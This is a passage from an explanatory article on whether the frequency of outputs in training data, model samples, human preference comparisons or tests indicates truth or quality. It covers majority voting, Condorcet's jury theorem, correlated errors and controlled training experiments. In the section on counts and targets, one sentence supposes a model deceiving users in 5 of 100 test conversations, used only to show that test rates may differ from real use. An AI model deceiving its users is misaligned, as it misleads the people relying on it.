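# Whether the frequency of a behaviour in training or feedback data indicates its quality

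## What is being counted, and what the count is meant to show

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Some sentences, claims and web pages occur in that text far more often than others. The same unevenness appears later in the answers a finished model gives, the responses human raters choose and the behaviours developers see when they test the model. Counting outputs takes less work than judging them, so developers often take a high count as a sign that an output is true, useful or preferred.

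A count, or frequency, is the number of times an output, claim, document or behaviour occurs in a given body of data. The target is the property the count is meant to indicate, such as truth or usefulness. A proxy is an easily measured quantity that people use in place of the target. Whether a count is a good proxy depends on how it came about, so judging it requires some knowledge of how developers build models.

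### From text to probabilities

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over a corpus and adjusts its internal numbers so that, at each point, it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of one) that comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose training data anyone can download. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

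The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the corpus. Suppose the same opening words occur ten times, followed seven times by "blue" and three times by "grey". If the model gives "blue" probability p and "grey" probability 1 − p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.7, so the model minimises its loss by matching the proportions in the data. If it put all its weight on "blue", its loss would be infinite, because it would have given "grey" a probability of zero.

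In *LLM Biases*, a study of recommender systems built like language models, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) prove that for any fixed context, the predictor with the lowest loss is the histogram of what followed that context in the training data. The proof assumes an idealised learner that can store a separate distribution for every context. A real network shares its parameters among contexts, most of which appeared in the training data once or never, so the proof shows the direction of training's effect but not its size. The paper also gives a reason to expect some exaggeration of differences in frequency. Early in training, frequent items get stronger updates than rare ones, and developers tend to stop when the average loss levels off, which can leave the rare items only partly learned.

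This loss does not measure whether a statement is true. Large corpora contain many factual errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that pretrained models can replicate them. If a corpus gives a right and a wrong answer to each problem exactly once, a model that only matches frequencies will split its probability evenly between them. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses this even split as the baseline in its experiments.

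How often a fact appears in training data is good evidence of whether a model will know it. Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be guessed from a pattern. They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once. But their theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, so the count predicts whether the model will recall what the text said, not whether the text was correct.

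### Drawing samples

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for a co-author's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

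Sampling several answers from a model and comparing them has become a common way to get a better answer, and also a way to produce new training data. The majority answer is the most frequent one, even if it appears in fewer than half the samples.

### Comparisons, reward models and reinforcement learning

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to turn it into an assistant. The developer first trains it further on examples of questions with good answers. People then pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, since most raters find it easier to compare two responses than to score either one. The developer then uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score.

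The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response i to response j at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))), where r_i and r_j are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of one point means i wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding a hundred points to every score would change none of them, and a score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy, not a measuring instrument. The score reflects whatever features the raters went by, on the kinds of response they happened to see.

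In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less so. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. In either case, only responses that the model produces receive scores, so an excellent answer that never appears among the samples is not rewarded.

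### Four counts and their targets

Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, use the number of copies of a document on the web as one of several signals of its usefulness as training text. They report from their own trials that documents with more copies are often better, though they concede that published evidence is limited.

The number of times an answer recurs among a model's samples is used as a proxy for whether it is true. The reasoning is that there are many ways to go wrong and few ways to go right, so correct attempts should agree on one answer while mistakes scatter. The birthday case fits this, since the three wrong dates all differed. But in another example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten independent trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The word has one D, so whichever answer was more common was a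 false majority, meaning a majority answer that is wrong.

Wins in human comparisons measure human preference, and people often also read them as evidence of usefulness or accuracy. Arena, a website where users compare anonymous responses from two models, counts such wins. Lambert attributes the very high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models to their livelier personality, and adds that making a model more fun has value in itself. That seems right if the goal is enjoyment, but the same wins are much weaker evidence of accuracy.

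People use the rate of a behaviour in a test as a proxy for its rate in real use. If a model deceives its user in 5 of 100 test conversations, they may conclude that it will do so in 5% of real ones. Here the target is itself a frequency, but there is the same kind of gap between proxy and target, because somebody chose those 100 conversations and may well have chosen them to provoke deception.

### Supply, selection and copying

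All four counts can go through the same bookkeeping:

count = supply × selection × copying

The number of times an output appears in the data is supply times selection times copying. Supply is how often the output is produced before anyone selects or judges it. Selection is the fraction that survives the judging, and copying is the average number of times each survivor then appears in the data. Once someone has decided where the judging happens, the equation is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful because anyone who applies it has to ask which factor made a count high.

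| Count | Target | Supply | Selection | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a document on the web | Usefulness as training text | Pages that people and programs write | Decisions to keep or share a page | Templates, mirror sites, repeated crawls |
| Repeats of an answer among samples | Truth | How readily the training text suggests each answer | Whatever in training or reasoning favours correct answers | One mistake carried into many samples |
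| Wins in human comparisons | Human preference | How often each kind of response enters a comparison | Raters' choices | Near-duplicate responses |
| Rate of a behaviour in a test | Rate in real use | How often the test gives occasion for the behaviour | Whether the model shows it when the occasion arises | Near-identical test prompts |

Of the three factors, only selection can carry information about quality, because only selection depends on what the output is like. A program that generates a million pages creates a large supply whether or not the pages are good. Copying can also happen regardless of quality. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found that the most repeated text in one web corpus, with 1.8 million copies, was a notice telling visitors to register before logging in.

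One objection is that people often copy things because they are good. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, attributes duplicates in web text partly to different users reposting well-regarded articles, and partly to boilerplate and repeated crawls of the same page. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that manual inspection of passages with only two to four copies also found a mixture, including ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposts. Developers also copy on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues remove duplicates from their corpus, then use quality to decide which documents to show the model more often than they occur in the stored data, a practice called upsampling.

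In these cases, any judgement counts as selection, wherever it occurs, and only mechanical repetition counts as copying. A reader who reposts an article after weighing its merits has selected it, while a crawler that saves the same page every month has only copied it. If writers state true things more often than false ones because they check their facts, that checking is also selection, even though it took place before the text existed. The distinction matters most for repeated samples from a model, since nobody judges anything between one draw and the next. Whatever their agreement shows about truth has to come from earlier selection, in training or in the model's own working. In practice selection and copying can be hard to separate, and a raw count does not show which of them produced each copy.

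### An example with two answers

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, giving answer A 90 times and answer B 10 times. Reviewers then keep 30% of the As and 90% of the Bs, which leaves 27 As and 9 Bs. In the kept data alone, A is three times as common as B, even though the reviewers kept Bs at three times the rate of As.

Even if the reviewers had liked B enough to keep every example, they would have kept only 10, against 27 As. Their preference shows up when we compare what they kept with what the model produced. A fell from 90% of the model's output to 75% of the selected data, while B rose from 10% to 25%. B's enrichment ratio (its share of the selected data divided by its share of the model's output) was therefore 2.5.

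If people then repost A until each kept copy has become four, the data will contain 108 copies of A and 9 of B. A now makes up 92% of the data, up from 90% of the original supply, so even an analyst who knew the supply, but not about the reposting, would conclude that the reviewers had favoured A. If a developer pretrains the next model on this data, training will push that model towards giving A about twelve times as often as B. The model's output then becomes a new supply, with a larger share of A than the original.

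### When the count does track quality

The count puts outputs in the right order when three conditions hold together.

For the counts to match the reviewers' opinion exactly, the model has to produce A and B equally often. If it had produced each 50 times, the same reviewers would have kept 15 As and 45 Bs.

Reviewers' choices have to depend on what the count is meant to show. The figures of 30% and 90% show that reviewers preferred B, but not why. If they preferred it only because it was longer or more familiar in its wording, then the counts of 15 and 45 accurately measure length or familiarity and may have no bearing on truth.

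There also has to be little copying, or copying that affects both answers equally. If every example appeared four times, 15 and 45 would become 60 and 180, and the ratio would stay the same. If only the examples of A appeared four times, the counts would be 60 and 45, and the answer that the reviewers liked less would again be the more common one.

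## Mathematical results: when the most common answer is the right one

How reliable is the majority answer when each sample from a model is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong? The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet gave the first mathematical answer in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Every voter has the same probability ρ of choosing the right one, and the voters are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. In the modern form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if ρ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and converges to 1. (The number has to be odd, to avoid ties.)

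Three voters are few enough to check by hand. If ρ is 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, which makes 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than a single voter. For n voters the same sum runs over every number k of right votes above n/2:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) ρ^k (1 − ρ)^(n−k)

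Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

| Voters | Majority right if ρ = 0.6 | Majority right if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

The last column mirrors the one before it. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is wrong in 97.9% of cases. Voting amplifies error just as much as truth because the formula depends on the truth only through ρ.

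Large groups are so decisive because the share of right votes tends to get closer to ρ as the number of voters grows. With 11 voters at ρ = 0.6, that share typically differs from 60% by about 15 percentage points, so it often falls below 50%. With 101 voters, it typically differs by about 5 points, so it rarely falls below 50%.

### More than two answers

Most questions have many possible wrong answers, so the right answer can win with far less than half the votes. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended the jury theorem to this case. The right answer only has to be more probable than each wrong answer separately, not more probable than all of them combined.

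Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of fourteen wrong answers 5% of the time. A single sample is wrong in 70% of cases, yet a vote among enough samples is almost always right. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, give one estimate of how many are enough. Let γ be the gap in probability between the most probable answer and the runner-up, and let A be the number of possible answers. They prove that a vote among K independent samples returns the most probable answer with probability at least

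1 − (A − 1) exp(−Kγ²/2)

In the example γ is 0.25 and A is 15, so 200 samples guarantee a success rate of 97%. For 50 samples the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove a sharper result in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, replacing γ²/2 with (√p₁ − √pₖ)² for each rival answer k, where p₁ is the probability of the right answer and pₖ that of the rival. This version guarantees about 93% with 50 samples. It does better because it accounts for more than the gap between the two probabilities: an answer with a probability of 5% rarely gets many more votes than expected.

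Both results concern the most probable answer, whether or not it is right. If a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote is right falls towards zero as samples accumulate. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also proves this. The wrong answer has a majority of the probability in the last column of the table, but 25% would be enough if the right answer had 20%.

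Yu and colleagues found such a case with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on problem 3 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The right answer was 4, but the model gave 2 more often. Its accuracy on that problem fell as they increased the number of votes to 30, while on problems 1 and 5 it rose and then levelled off. They ran only five trials at each setting, so the curves are rough, but each moves in the direction the theorem predicts.

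Which answer is most probable depends on the sampling method as well as the model. Dufour and colleagues give a small example in which an answer is two successive choices between A and B, the right answer is AB, and the model gives the right letter a probability of about 60% at each step. If the software uses fresh randomness at each step, AB comes out 36% of the time, ahead of AA and BB at 24% each. If it draws one random preference between the letters and keeps it for both steps, AB falls to 20% and AA and BB rise to 40% each. The model's scores are the same in both cases, but a vote over many samples would pick the right answer only under the first method.

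The result also depends on which outputs are counted as the same answer. If "1/2" and "0.5" are counted separately, a right answer with 40% of the samples can split into 22% and 18% and lose to a wrong one with 30%. Voting theorists study a similar problem under the name "clones".

### Bias and variation

A majority answer can be wrong because the model favours a wrong answer, or because the model favours the right answer but a small sample happened to produce a different majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes to improve a method that trains models on their own majority answers.

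Take a question with two possible answers, and let ρ now be the probability that one sample is right. The population majority is the answer that would win among an unlimited number of samples, so it is right if ρ is above one half and wrong if ρ is below. Three quantities describe a vote among m samples:

- B is 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- V is the probability that the majority among the m samples differs from the population majority.
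- U is the probability that the majority among the m samples is wrong.

They are linked by an exact equation:

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

When B is 0, this reduces to U = V, and the vote is wrong only when the sample misses the population majority. When B is 1, it becomes U = 1 − V, and the vote is right only when the sample misses that majority.

In the earlier table, V with 11 samples is 24.7% whether ρ is 0.6 or 0.4, but U is 24.7% when ρ is 0.6 and 75.3% when ρ is 0.4. With 101 samples, V drops to 2.1%, so U is 2.1% when ρ is 0.6 and 97.9% when ρ is 0.4. The ninety extra samples make V about twelve times smaller but don't change B, which depends only on whether ρ is above or below one half.

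With more than two answers, the equation still holds when B is 0. When B is 1, a sample that misses the population majority may give another wrong answer, so U is at least 1 − V.

Wang and colleagues also give an upper limit on V for any ρ other than one half:

V ≤ exp(−2m|ρ − 1/2|²)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of independent draws is to stray far from its expected value. For ρ = 0.6 or 0.4 the exponent is −0.02m. With 11 samples the limit is 80%, far above the true value of 24.7%. With 101 samples it is 13%, and with 1,001 it is about two in a billion. The limit is too loose to be much use for a handful of samples, but it shows that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of ρ's distance from one half. At ρ = 0.6, 231 samples are enough to guarantee that V is below 1%, while at ρ = 0.51 the same guarantee takes about 23,000.

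### From one question to many

A developer usually wants to know how voting performs over a whole set of questions. Let α be the share of questions on which B is 1. If ρ always differs from one half by at least γ, Wang and colleagues show that the average error of the vote is within exp(−2mγ²) of α. With enough samples, the error rate of voting is therefore close to the share of questions on which the model favours a wrong answer.

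Political philosophers had already reached the same limit using a version of the jury theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In this version, the voters' accuracy varies with the circumstances, such as whether the shared evidence is misleading. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right converges to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. If each question put to a model counts as one set of circumstances, and none is exactly balanced, this limit is 1 − α.

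That version also gives a condition under which larger groups are reliably better. Accuracy must lie above one half by any given distance at least as often as it lies below one half by that distance. If this condition fails, voting can reduce accuracy. Suppose ρ is 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half. A single sample is right 62.5% of the time, and a vote among three is right 66.1% of the time. But a vote among 101 is right only about 58% of the time, and the limit is 50%, because with enough samples the vote gets every question in the second half wrong. An improvement from one sample to three is therefore weak evidence about how accurate a vote among a hundred would be.

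### Why votes alone cannot expose a false majority

Suppose a model answers "yes" in 60% of a very large number of samples and "no" in 40%. If the truth is "yes", ρ is 0.6 and B is 0, and if the truth is "no", ρ is 0.4 and B is 1. The votes have the same probabilities in both cases, so no statistical test on any number of votes can tell the cases apart. The philosophers Goodin and Estlund make this point about elections, where a 60–40 result implies that the average voter is right either 60% or 40% of the time, without showing which.

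The ambiguity remains even when agreement is strong, because a split of 95 to 5 fits a ρ of 0.95 and a ρ of 0.05 equally well. Wang and colleagues therefore describe B as generally unidentifiable without external supervision. In one of their training runs, a small model was trained on its own majority answers to hard competition problems. Its answers to each problem became almost unanimous, but nearly all of the majority answers remained wrong.

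Outside information can settle the matter. An answer key or a program that checks solutions may reveal B directly for a given question. Without these, a developer may know that the model's majority answer was right 80% of the time on similar questions, which is a reason to trust it about that far on a new one. That figure is also outside information, because it came from an answer key for the earlier questions. The common argument that wrong answers vary while right answers agree relies on outside information too, since it is a claim about how a model's errors arise. The claim may be true of one subject and false of another, and the votes on a single question cannot confirm it.

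### Independent samples with a shared leaning

For a fixed question, repeated samples from one model are usually independent in the sense that the jury theorem requires, although people often say they are not. The software draws each sample without reference to the others. But the samples all come from the same distribution, so a hundred of them are a hundred independent pieces of evidence about what that one model tends to answer.

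A correlation does appear when the calculation runs over many questions. If the first sample is right, the question is probably an easy one for this model, so the second is more likely to be right too. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the size of this correlation as

r = Var(ρ) / (ρ̄(1 − ρ̄))

where ρ̄ is the average accuracy of a single sample and Var(ρ) measures how much accuracy varies between questions. If ρ is 0.89 on half the questions and 0.31 on the other half, the average is 0.6, the variance is 0.0841 and r is 0.35. None of this involves one sample influencing another. It reflects only the unevenness of the questions.

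Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this account on 13 openly available models. They used the spread of each model's answers to each question to predict the accuracy of votes among up to 30 samples, and were off by about half a percentage point on average. The test is partly circular, since the spreads came from the same runs as the votes, but it would probably have failed if the samples had affected one another.

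They also show that, for questions scored as right or wrong, even a vote over unlimited samples cannot change average accuracy by more than 2ρ̄(1 − ρ̄)(1 − r). At an average accuracy of 60% and an r of 0.9, that is 4.8 percentage points in either direction. A high r means that ρ is close to 0 or 1 on most questions, so a single sample nearly always gives the same answer as the vote.

### Different voters with correlated errors

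Using a panel of different models or people can change the population majority, which repeated sampling from one model cannot do. Suppose three models answer a question correctly with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. Taking more samples from the first model makes its majority vote more likely to be wrong. Samples drawn equally from all three are right 53% of the time, so a majority vote over enough of them is almost certain to be right.

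This works only if the models do not all tend to make the same mistake. Voters who never communicate may still err together, because they rely on the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer that voters are statistically independent because they don't influence each other. A secret ballot prevents jurors from copying one another, but the same lying witness can still mislead them all. Similarly, two models trained on the same inaccurate web page can both repeat its error, even if neither has received the other's output.

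Unequal ability can also make a majority vote less reliable than the best voter, even when errors are independent. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority of the three is right 79% of the time, so anyone who knew which voter was best would do better to ignore the other two.

### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics translates correlation into a loss of votes. Suppose that n voters are equally accurate and that r is the correlation between any two of them in being right or wrong. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write σ² for the variance of one score. The variance of the total is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

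σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent voters would give σ² divided by their number. The correlated group therefore has the same variance as an independent group of size

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 25 voters and r = 0.35, the denominator is 1 + 24 × 0.35 = 9.4, so the 25 votes are equivalent to about 2.7 independent votes. More voters would add little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.9 here.

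This is exact for the variance of an average but only a guide for a majority vote, because the variance does not determine how often the majority is wrong. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an earlier paper by Fortuna and Bertalanič, estimates the majority's accuracy by assuming that the number of right votes follows a bell curve. For 25 voters who are each right 60% of the time, with r = 0.35, this approximation gives an accuracy of 63%, compared with 85% for independent voters.

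Two panels with those same figures show how far off the approximation can be. On 35% of questions, all the members of the first panel repeat a single source that is right 60% of the time, and on the rest they answer independently. Its majority is right in 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 85% of cases, or 76%. The second panel faces the uneven questions described earlier, with every member right 89% of the time on one half and 31% on the other. Its majority is right on almost every question in the first half and about 2% of those in the second, or 51% overall. A member chosen at random from either panel would be right 60% of the time, so voting helps the first panel considerably but hurts the second. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of panels of language models used as judges, therefore supplements the effective number with a second measure that accounts for the whole pattern of correlations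 between judges.

Correlation among members also makes a panel look more certain than it should. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels whose members are each right 70% of the time. On about 5% of questions, at most one of 14 independent members dissents. Moderate correlation in the hidden scores behind the members' answers raised this to between 17% and 18%, and stronger correlation raised it to 37%, although no member became more accurate. The chance that the whole panel is wrong also rises. Because the panels are simulated, the figures illustrate the effect but don't estimate its size for real models.

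### What only measurement can supply

No theorem gives α, the share of questions on which a model's most common answer is wrong. Measuring it requires questions with known answers and enough samples per question to identify the most common answer. If that answer were wrong on 100 of 500 questions, the estimate would be 20%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points from the choice of questions. The estimate would apply only to questions of the same kind, and it wouldn't show which answers to new questions were wrong.

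The size of r also has to be estimated from questions with known answers, since it describes how voters tend to be right or wrong together. It depends on the test as well as on the voters. A test that mixes very easy questions with very hard ones will produce a high r even for models with little else in common, because nearly all of them get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. A published r is therefore a poor guide to how the same models would err together on different questions.

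## Training experiments: what a model learns from how often it sees something

Training pushes a model towards the proportions in its training text, but real networks match them only roughly. To study the difference, some researchers train small models on text they wrote themselves, so they know how often each thing appears in it. Others take a model that has already been trained and compare its answers with counts from its training text or from similar text.

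### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems of four types, including factoring and differentiation. In the main experiments, each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. Because the two solutions were equally frequent, frequency cannot explain any preference a model shows for one over the other.

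Some of the models learned from text with random errors. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11, which would not help predict the error in the next problem. Other models learned from text in which a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c, produced every error on problems of the same type. A model can learn such a rule the same way it learns the true one.

Krestnikov then gave each model a problem and computed the probability of the correct solution and of every incorrect solution that the error-generating program could have written. With random errors there were 12 of these per problem on average. The correct solution's share is

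share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …)

Frequency alone would give an even split, so a model with no preference scores exactly 50%, however it divides the other half among the incorrect solutions. The table gives averages over four training runs. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pairwise test, random errors | Share, one false rule |
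|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The largest models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solutions when the alternatives were random errors. A second corpus, made by a different program, gave almost the same figure at that size, 59.4%. Something other than frequency therefore gave the correct solutions a modest advantage over random errors, but they had no advantage over the single false rule at any model size.

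Small models give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, all of which lowers the share for the truth, so the very low shares in the second column do not mean that small models prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, where the share should be 100%, the largest models scored 99.7% and the smallest only 64.1%. This effect could hide a weak preference in the small models. On the second corpus, a preference was already visible at 12 million parameters.

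The figures for the false rule are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. For problems whose solutions were equally long, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

One explanation for the advantage over random errors is that a network needs less storage for one rule than for thousands of unrelated mistakes. To test this, Krestnikov made a false rule progressively more complicated, so that a model had to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants to apply it. If models tend to learn whatever takes less storage, the correct share should have risen with the number of constants. At 86 million parameters, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

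That experiment also produced an exception to the main result. The simplest version of the false rule adds one constant to the first multiplication in a calculation and leaves the later steps correct. Although this rule is consistent, models of every size still gave the correct solutions more than half of the probability. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the true one. Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference.

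### Why the pairwise test gives a higher figure

Most earlier experiments on contradictory data used a simpler, pairwise test of whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular incorrect solution. The 86-million-parameter models did so 87.4% of the time. That is 37.4 points above an even chance, about four times the 9-point excess in the share.

The gap arises because the model divides probability among different incorrect solutions. If a model puts 50% on the correct solution and 5% on each of ten incorrect ones, it is as likely to be wrong as right, but the correct solution wins every pairwise comparison by 50% to 5%.

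Krestnikov demonstrated the problem by training the smallest models on text with several competing false rules, where the program picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, while the share went from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, pairwise accuracy reached 90.1% and the share fell to 38.7%. An early version of the paper used the jump in pairwise accuracy as its main evidence for the storage explanation, but Krestnikov withdrew that argument after measuring the share.

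But the pairwise result has some practical meaning. A user who takes the model's most probable answer benefits when the probability of error is split among many wrong answers, because the right answer can then be the most probable even if its probability is below half. When 86-million-parameter models wrote solutions by always choosing the most probable next token, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, and those trained on the false rules solved 35.5%. Random errors therefore did less damage than an equal number of consistent ones.

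### False patterns that a model can learn

Krestnikov repeated the comparison with larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each problem had about 17 possible false answers, and the corpora differed in how the program chose which one to print. When it chose at random, the correct share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. When a single digit in the problem determined the choice, so that the model could learn which error went with which problem, the correct share was between 43.1% and 44.7%. Making the choice depend on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, raised the share to between 47.6% and 49.2%.

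A share below 50% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct answer was still more probable than the one false answer that the corpus used. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had 65.1% of the two answers' combined probability. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the share may be lower because the model was less sure of its arithmetic. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the advantage of correct answers disappears when a model can predict the errors.

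Frequency strongly affects which solution a model prefers when the errors are consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and this rose to 90% when 80% of the solutions followed it. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Frequency mattered less when the errors were random. With four different errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would get from frequency alone.

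Krestnikov found the same weakness with ordinary prose. In half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, a program replaced names according to one fixed list, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". The trained models preferred the original version of a new paragraph only 46% to 49% of the time. Models can therefore learn a consistent falsehood as well as the truth when both occur equally often, at least at this size.

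### Chess players as voters

If people's errors are scattered enough, a model trained on their work can do better than they do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. They gave the models only the text of the moves and the result, without the players' ratings or the rules.

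The models' playing strength depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the most probable move. At a temperature of 1, it draws moves according to the model's probabilities. Close to 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. At temperatures near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

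Zhang and colleagues explain the gains as an implicit vote. In the idealised case where the model matches the frequencies exactly, its probabilities are an average of the players' own. Sampling at a temperature of 1 then gives an average of their results, which cannot exceed the best player's. Always taking the most probable move is like holding a majority vote among the players at every turn.

The change in play fits this account. Lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by the chess program Stockfish, only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the improvement was over five percentage points. A vote would have this effect if it changed few ordinary moves but removed an occasional serious blunder.

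A vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured how much moves varied in common positions and found the least variety in the games of players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a stronger player who makes such errors. This explanation is plausible but rests on three datasets. Both successful models stopped near 1500, so a limit on how well a network with 50 million parameters can play would also explain why the third model gained nothing.

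In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues controlled the errors directly. They invented facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each believed some of these facts and random falsehoods in place of the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs written from these beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it instead sampled answers according to their probabilities (a temperature of 1), its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. About 20 experts knew a typical fact and the other 80 believed many different falsehoods, so the true answer was the most common one even though most of the text was wrong.

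Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also studied what happens when people write mostly about what they know. In their simulation, the probability that an expert writes down a given fact is

p = αs + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy on that subject and α sets how closely the experts keep to their own subjects. If α is 1, an expert with 90% accuracy states the fact 90% of the time when it comes up, and one with 1% accuracy states it 1% of the time. If α is 0, everyone always states it.

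One such specialist might write alongside 50 other people who are each 1% accurate and share the same misconception. At α = 1, each round of writing produces on average about 0.8 correct statements and at most 0.6 incorrect ones, so the truth is more common. At α = 0.8, the 50 others write far more often, and the figures become 0.9 correct and about 10 incorrect. This small change in who chooses to write makes the misconception more common, although nobody's knowledge has changed. In the simulations, models reached high accuracy when there were enough experts and α was close to 1, even if each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Frequency tracked the truth there because people kept quiet about unfamiliar subjects, which is a form of selection.

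### From small models to deployed ones

Because these researchers set the counts themselves, they can attribute differences in the models to differences in the training text. The effects may differ in size in a deployed model, which learns from trillions of tokens, where a false claim may appear beside corrections, named sources and evidence about who wrote it. Krestnikov's mathematics problems contain none of these, so the models had only the solutions to learn from. They might have filtered out a consistent false rule if other text had contradicted it.

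Model size doesn't obviously change the result. The correct share against random errors showed no upward trend as Krestnikov's models grew from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, although the training runs were short. But developers also post-train the models they deploy. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, such as fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, and it can make an answer more or less likely regardless of how common it was on the web. Krestnikov therefore makes no claims about production models.

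Studies of finished models avoid these problems, but researchers can't control the training data. Frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are and how much related text there is. Any of these differences could produce a correlation between frequency and accuracy.

### Frequency and factual recall

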